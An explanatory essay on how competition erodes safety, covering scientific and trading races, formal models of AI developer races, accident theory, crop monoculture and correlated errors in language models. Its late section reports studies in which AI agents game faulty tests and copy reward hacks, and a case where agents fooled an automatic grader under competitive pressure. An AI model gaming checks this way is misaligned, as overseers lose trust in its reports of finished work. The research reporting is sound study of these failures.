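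Scientists face a similar temptation when they race to publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, so every month spent improving a structure increases the risk that another team will publish first. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when each team collected its data and when it submitted its structure. It also scores the structures on objective measures of quality, such as how closely a structure fits the experimental data.

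Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, so scientists were doing poorer work on some of the structures that mattered most.

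Allowing for the size and complexity of the protein shrank the quality gap by only about 10%, so the gap does not seem to be mainly due to important proteins being harder to study. The gap was smaller among publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race.

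When the study compared projects led by the same scientist, about three quarters of the gap remained. This suggests that individual scientists lower their standards when they expect a race, and that the gap is not just a result of careless scientists choosing the popular proteins. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in this comparison, so the evidence that they do so by rushing is weaker. However, a survey experiment supports that explanation. Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed, and researchers from several fields planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks on the more competitive ones.

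Other teams later repaired most of the poor structures, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and argue it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Some of this spending may have led to earlier discoveries, which are valuable too.

Experiments with volunteers show a weaker effect. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (Huber et al., 2023) tested whether competition makes people behave less morally, using 45 of the experimental designs submitted by invited research teams. Across about 18,000 participants, competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, but the results varied considerably between designs. This counts against the idea that rivalry by itself makes most people much less honest. The experiments provide little evidence about selection, because nobody in a short online experiment goes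 bankrupt or takes over a market.

### Racing for milliseconds

In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a fibre-optic cable that cut the round trip for data between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster connections soon made the cable obsolete, as the economist Eric Budish recounted in *Viewpoint* (2023), a talk on the design of financial markets.

Three milliseconds can be worth that much because most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose ten equally fast trading firms follow a share, and one of them has offered to sell it at $10. Public news then raises its value to $10.05. The seller sends a message to withdraw the offer, while the other nine send messages to buy at the old price. Each message has the same chance of arriving first, so nine times out of ten the seller has to sell at $10. With N firms, the chance of this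 is (N − 1)/N.

Firms make up for these losses by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so ordinary investors pay for the race. If all ten firms buy a faster connection, their odds of winning stay the same and each is poorer by the price of the connection. No firm can safely refuse to buy one, because it would lose nearly every race. Budish found that between 2005 and 2011, competition to trade faster did not erode the profits from these races. The profits seemed to stay constant and kept going to whoever was fastest.

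Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed changing the rules instead of restraining the firms. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then hold an auction with a single price for all trades. A firm with a 3-millisecond advantage could use it only on news that arrived in the last 3 of every 100 milliseconds. Everyone would see earlier news before the auction, so firms that wanted an underpriced share would have to outbid one another, and competition would be mostly on price.

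Measuring how much is at stake requires data on the losers of each race as well as the winners, but ordinary market records omit the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used message data from the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each of the largest stocks had about one race a minute, and a race typically lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses, according to Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*.

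The average race was worth only about half of the smallest amount by which a price can change. But races are so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. They calculate that ending the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in, as Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. That may be true of fast trading in general, but the $5 billion covers only the races. Batch auctions would let firms keep their computers while making a tiny lead in speed worth much less.

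### Is competition really to blame?

Competition often makes products safer. Carmakers advertise their crash protection, and many parents pay extra for a safer child seat. Competition can also improve service. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more goods in stock. Critics of the race-to-the-bottom argument therefore blame externalities. They argue that firms neglect harm that buyers cannot see or that falls on somebody else. If buyers bore all of a product's risks and understood them, competition would give them as much safety as they were willing to pay for.

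Buyers are sometimes willing to pay very little for safety. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 extra in the 1950s, only about 2% of its customers bought them. Most drivers evidently did not want seat belts, so rivalry between carmakers seems an unlikely reason that cars lacked them.

Exhaust fumes are different because they mostly harm people other than the buyer, who cannot easily check what the car emits. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that combined data on cars' actual emissions with two measures of competition: the carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. The study concluded that fierce competition leads to more cheating. Competition among carmakers can therefore improve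 safety, which buyers look for, while also increasing pollution.

Alexander's essay allows for much of this. A coffee plantation in a fiercely competitive market still has to please customers and attract workers, which limits how badly it can treat either group. This protection fails if the owner finds a poisonous pesticide that raises yields without customers knowing about it. Alexander lists other restraints, including spare resources, physical limits, agreements and laws, but fears that new technology will weaken them. This fear is most convincing for markets in which any firm that spends a little extra soon goes out of business. But many firms have spare profit, loyal customers or a product that rivals cannot easily copy, and can afford costly standards.

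There are still two reasons not to put all the blame on externalities. One is that competitors can hurt each other even when no outsider suffers. Whatever one spends on winning lowers the others' chances, so together they spend too much, as the trading firms did on their cables. Formal models of races describe this effect in detail. Strictly speaking, this harm is also an externality, since each firm harms its rivals, so the dispute is partly about how to define the term.

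The other reason is that competition can make an existing externality worse. Dirty exhaust harms the neighbours whether or not the garage that passed the car has a rival nearby. But the number of rivals mattered in New York, which the externality alone does not explain.

Competition may not have mattered much, however. Earlier studies of an older kind of emissions test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages falsely passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. One more rival nearby adds only about one in a hundred. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient garage. But it suggests that much of the cheating would continue even if no garage had a rival nearby.

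What a government should do depends partly on which explanation is right. A well-enforced fine can work under either, because it makes pollution expensive for monopolists and competitive firms alike. Reducing the number of competitors is riskier. It may help where customers ask for the harm, since a garage with no rivals has less need to please them by giving a false pass. But it would not protect a town downstream of a monopolist that pollutes to save money.

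## Models of races between developers

Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have built formal models of *developer races*, in which rivals compete to be first to build or deploy a technology and taking precautions slows them down. A developer who finishes second may get very little, whereas a fish farm that earns less than its neighbour this year can still sell fish next year. Researchers use the models to work out how much safety rational rivals would give up, and under what conditions. They disagree about whether fewer rivals would be safer, and about whether rivals should know how much progress the others have made.

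### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
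4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

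The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, this lets the least able team draw level with the most able one. If µ is 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They begin with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team may be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is.

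Suppose there are two such teams, µ and e are both 1, and both teams have chosen a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the better odds raise its expected value by about 0.008. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.003 overall, and the other team has the same reason to lower its safety level.

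The two teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where each would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005 from a further cut. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at complete safety.

For n teams, the general result is:

s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. In the example, adding a third team would raise it from 50% to 67%, and having five teams would raise it to 80%. With two teams, halving µ would raise it to 75%, because corner-cutting would then matter more. Halving enmity instead would reduce it to zero.

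### What rivals know about each other

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes few precautions, because it otherwise has little chance of winning. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger depends on how close the two most capable teams are.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and an almost 30% chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2. The second team could then win only by giving up all its precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could choose complete safety and still win.

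The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, enmity = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three. When teams know their own capability, secrecy between them is safer than openness in the first row but more dangerous in the second, where skill matters little and the teams are less hostile.

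More teams usually mean more risk, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes a state very likely to win. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety makes victory much more likely. They found that openness about states' capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when a race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, openness is safer because states that know they are far behind compete less.

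Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the theory but does not test it, because they chose their cases as illustrations.

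### States that are ahead or behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology, such as a new kind of autonomous weapon. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait to learn more. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

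The trade-off between safety and performance is steep if the most powerful version of a technology is much more dangerous than the weaker one. Making the powerful version safer may not reduce the overall risk, because states may respond by using it more. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, although a much larger reduction would make one less likely.

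The second finding of Stafford and colleagues concerns the state that is behind:

- If it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, or does not much mind losing, it waits. The race then becomes more dangerous if it catches up.
- If it is hostile and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it gambles. The leader may then take more risk as well, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In this case, the race becomes safer if the weaker state catches up.

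This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a race is most dangerous when it is close and the teams know each other's capabilities. The results differ because the teams in that model cannot learn. In the race between states, a state that catches up has learned how to get the same performance more safely, so it has less need to take risks.

Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. The leader might also persuade a rival to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes work without outside enforcement.

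### Why recklessness can persist

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) explains why the threat of a catastrophe that would kill developers too may not be enough to make them hold back. In the model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

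A developer that is stricter than a rival can loosen its restrictions to the rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win determines how reckless they are. Complete recklessness is always one possible equilibrium, because if all the others have dropped every restriction, a careful developer would reduce its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

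Even the safest equilibrium can be very dangerous. Suppose every developer thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. In Polborn's numerical example, the result depends on how much a small advantage counts:

| A 10% stronger technology beats one rival | Catastrophe with two developers | Catastrophe with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 57% of the time | 7% | 4% |
| 95% of the time | 42% | 32% |

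A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. The risk is highest with two developers, at least if neither values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. With more rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat all of them, so developers have less reason to take risks to build it.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety restrictions always weaken the technology, that one developer's carelessness can destroy everyone, and that the others cannot protect themselves by being careful. They also assume that the developers choose at the same time, without a binding agreement.

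*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a later paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.) In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part of them on speed, and the risk rises. Advice on mergers therefore depends on whether a firm gains speed by loosening restrictions or by moving money and staff away from safety.

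When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda (UChicago Harris, 2026) explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result about timing. If a catastrophe would be equally bad whoever caused it, the danger doesn't affect each developer's decision about whether to go first, however large the catastrophe would be.

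### Slowing down together

Rivals may do better if they can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms are more likely to slow down together if safety research is fast, the danger is high and they care about the distant future. But they may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop the technology.

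According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two such firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities was safest, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot respond if a rival breaks an understanding.

Self-interest can even favour stopping. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that loses the race still keeps part of the benefit if no catastrophe occurs, while racing brings a chance of catastrophe, set at 15% for the winner. A country may then prefer a moratorium if going faster would do little to improve its chances of winning.

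### When regulation helps and when it harms

Developers may copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race each other and tend to imitate the most successful. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed v, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

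In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything a developer earns on the way. If everyone is unsafe, they finish v times as fast, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. The developers as a group are therefore better off being safe only if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/v

Which behaviour spreads is a separate matter. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against another unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, being unsafe wins three times as much of the prize and wins it v times as fast. Safety therefore spreads only if 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

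p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to. Below 33%, they take risks and are better off on average, so forcing them to be safe would do harm. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if all of them were safe but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps only in this zone, which grows with the number of developers in each race.

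The fish farms could protect their lake by threatening to retaliate, but the same threat does not work in a short race between developers. An unsafe developer takes the lead in the first round, and a rival that copies it afterwards is too late to catch up.

In a long race, regular income from products matters more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually do well. The dilemma can then reverse. At some low levels of risk, developers would gain by being bolder, and strict monitoring would hold them back.

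Governments should be careful with this advice, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also consider setbacks that spread to other developers in the race, but a company's customers and neighbours have no payoff in the model. If a drug company could injure patients by skipping a trial, a risk below 33% could still be a good reason to regulate.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a second paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), models a race in which safe developers can slow down unsafe ones or speed up other safe ones, but lose some of their own speed by doing so. For instance, a safe developer might report an unsafe rival's misconduct, or share staff and knowledge with another safe developer. Punishment could make unsafe behaviour rarer but could also slow useful innovation. Rewards avoided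 that problem in several of the scenarios.

### An experiment with volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the later choices of 338 of them. Each participant ran a company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did.

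A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance: that participants would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that those with a greater taste for risk would choose it more often. The data supported neither. One possible reason is that participants could win by taking only a small risk. In a nine-round race against an opponent who never chose Unsafe, choosing it once was enough to win, and carried only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group.

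In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants responded to their rivals' choices. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the participant's first choice. The estimates show no such caution among leaders who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

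Language models have since played the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models adopted more extreme policies than people did.

### How the models compare

| Model | Main assumption | Prediction | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The best score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster | Enmity, knowledge and usually extra teams add risk | Less enmity, mergers |
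| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck also affects who wins | Openness is riskier than secrecy only if small leads are decisive | Less enmity, openness in less decisive races |
| Stafford and colleagues | States learn over time and can wait | A hostile and capable state that is behind will gamble | Less enmity, large improvements in safety |
| Polborn | The least careful developer sets the risk for all | Everyone is equally reckless, and two rivals are the worst case | Less reward for a small advantage |
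| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety | More firms add risk | Mergers, credible promises to go slower |
| Han and colleagues | Developers copy success, and setbacks fall on developers | Unsafe behaviour can spread even when it leaves developers worse off | Regulation in the dilemma zone |

The most consistent advice is to make losing less damaging, for example through joint projects or by sharing the benefits. Advice about mergers and secrecy is much less reliable, because it changes with the assumptions. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness in a real race well enough to choose between the models.

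Most of the models also have a single prize and a single disaster. Real companies usually sell a series of products, and a late product may still make money. Technologies also tend to have small accidents before large ones, and the small accidents can warn developers and drive customers away from careless firms. These models leave out such warnings, so they may exaggerate the danger where accidents are frequent and visible.

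The developers in the models also agree on how dangerous each choice is. In practice they often disagree, and the one who worries least may take the greatest risk without feeling reckless. In Polborn's model, one such developer would be enough to lower everyone's standards.

The models' most serious weakness is the assumption that precautions always slow a developer down or make its product less powerful. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. An AI assistant that ignores instructions, for example, is dangerous and hard to sell. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the most competitive design may sometimes also reduce shared risks, but they think trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying. Competition can encourage the kinds of safety that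 customers look for, as it does with child seats, so the models are more useful for precautions that customers never notice, such as delaying a release by several months to test for a rare failure.

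## How harm spreads through a system and why correction comes late

Real failures usually begin small, with a leaking valve or a diseased plant, whereas most of the race models assume that one developer's failure harms everyone at once. A local flaw can grow into a systemic side effect in four ways. Small harms may add up until they pass a threshold, or one failure may set off others in a tightly connected system. Many users may share a weakness that makes them all fail together, or people or machines may copy one another's bad behaviour.

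### Harm that adds up

Suppose a lake can break down 10 tonnes of waste a year, and nine farms each release 1 tonne into it. The water stays clean. Two more farms then open, and 1 tonne a year starts to accumulate. If fish begin to die once the lake holds 20 tonnes, an inspector who looks only at the fish will find nothing wrong for 20 years.

Recovery can be just as slow. If the two new farms close when the fish begin to die, the pollution in the lake will fall by 1 tonne a year and take another 20 years to clear. Closing all eleven would clear it in two years but cost much more. Lead from petrol and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer also built up for decades before governments acted.

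### Failures that interact

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some accidents result from the way a system is built, even if everyone in it is careful. These "normal accidents" are rare, but he thinks they are inevitable in systems that have two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that the system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

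A dam is simple but tightly coupled. A break is easy to understand, but it floods the valley at once. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for a teacher who falls ill. Nuclear power stations are both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when four failures occurred at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a new safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted.

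Complexity is hard to manage because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, but a hundred can interact in 4,950. Adding a safety device also adds possible interactions, because the device is another part. Perrow therefore recommends abandoning or redesigning the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

The theory does not cover the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters, which Perrow says were not normal accidents because people made large, avoidable mistakes. A rival school, high reliability theory, emphasises that organisations can improve safety through training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. Perrow cites a study of near misses with American nuclear weapons that supported his view, but accidents in such systems are so rare that it is hard to test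 either theory well.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

Perrow's theory does not require anyone to be under pressure, although he thinks pressure to produce more makes small failures more common. Pressure is central to *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He pictures an organisation as moving in a space with three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third.

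Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to avoid overwork. Both tend to move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while they continue.

Backup safeguards make this drift harder to notice. Suppose a chemical plant has four safeguards, and each independently fails in one emergency out of ten. All four will fail together in one emergency out of 10,000. If the staff let three lapse to save money, the plant will have no working safeguard in one emergency out of ten, but an ordinary day there will look the same as before. Rasmussen expects safeguards to decay this way wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

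Rasmussen's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Other people had moved it to a new port, changed how it docked and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save money in one part of the business, and none could see the full danger. He concludes that if the crew had avoided the final error, something else would very likely have caused the accident later.

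This account fits many accident reports, but those reports are a biased sample because, as Perrow points out, nobody investigates the plants where the same conditions did not lead to an accident. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift, which shows that the account is consistent but not that real companies behave this way.

Rasmussen also blames competition for the Chernobyl disaster, but the plant was run by the Soviet state and had no competitors. Pressure to meet a target may cause drift even without competitors.

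### One weakness in a whole crop

Four safeguards protect much less if they all share a defect. American farmers learned something similar in 1970, when a disease struck most of the country's corn.

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two varieties. Workers used to pull the tassels off the seed-bearing plants by hand so that the plants couldn't pollinate themselves. In the 1960s, companies cut this cost by breeding corn with "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm". Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and this kind prevented the plants from producing working pollen. *The Corn Blight Problem* (Bauer) reports that an estimated 85% to 90% of American corn carried it by 1970.

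Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had done little damage in the United States until a new strain appeared that was especially harmful to plants with the Texas cytoplasm. During 1970 the new strain spread from Florida to Minnesota and Canada. Bauer puts the national loss at about 15% of the crop, although this includes drought damage. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that the epidemic cost about $1 billion at the time.

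Farmers were growing many different hybrids, so the crop looked more varied than it was. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant scientist Art Hooker drew attention to the problem in the spring of 1970, just before the epidemic.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the seed industry was unlucky rather than grossly negligent. Scientists had found the new strain in the Philippines in 1961, so the companies had some warning, but they could hardly have predicted how fast it would spread. Still, their choices determined how much damage the disease could do. A disease that halves the yield of one type of seed reduces a country's harvest by 45% if that type fills 90% of the fields, but by only 5% if it fills 10%. With ten types of seed, such diseases might occur more often, so the average loss could be similar, but each loss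 would be small enough for farmers to make up from stored grain and other seed.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies can also share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In a second set of 349 models, those with the same basic architecture also agreed more. Some agreement is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

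*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar architectures could all contribute to these correlations.

Shared errors are a problem for anyone who uses several models to check each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and estimated how many independent judges they were worth:

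effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Human annotators were equivalent to about 4 to 6 independent votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

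Using models from different families to check claims may not catch many more false ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, mixing families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. It also depends on how often each model errs, so a more accurate checker can be more useful than a less similar one.

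Diversity can still be useful even when versions tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Yet taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, so rewriting those parts might help more than adding another model.

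A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how shared judgements could harm people. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Many of the rejected applicants may have been poorly qualified, so shared mistakes probably explain only part of the difference. But applicants whom the models wrongly reject have few other firms to apply to.

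### Cheating that spreads by copying

A flaw can also spread among AI agents that seldom show it on their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The agents were told not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

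Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In another experiment, catching cheats did not stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. One likely reason is that the record showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

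Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The team experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect, because in those Vaid could change the record while keeping everything else the same.

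The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models copied accepted cheats too, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The cheating also didn't always last, as none of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a similar case from a Google DeepMind project in which researchers had not planted a cheater. A group of 100 agents had solved 37 of 71 open problems when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. DeepMind wrote that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

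### Why correction comes late

People often discover a technology's harm only after they have come to depend on it. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become difficult and expensive.

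When seed companies adopted the Texas cytoplasm before the corn blight, for example, they could have kept several kinds of seed in wide use, but they did not know about the cytoplasm's weakness. By the end of 1970 they knew, but replacing the seed took time, and many farmers planted vulnerable corn again in 1971. Bauer credits cool, dry weather in the middle of that summer with doing the most to limit the damage.

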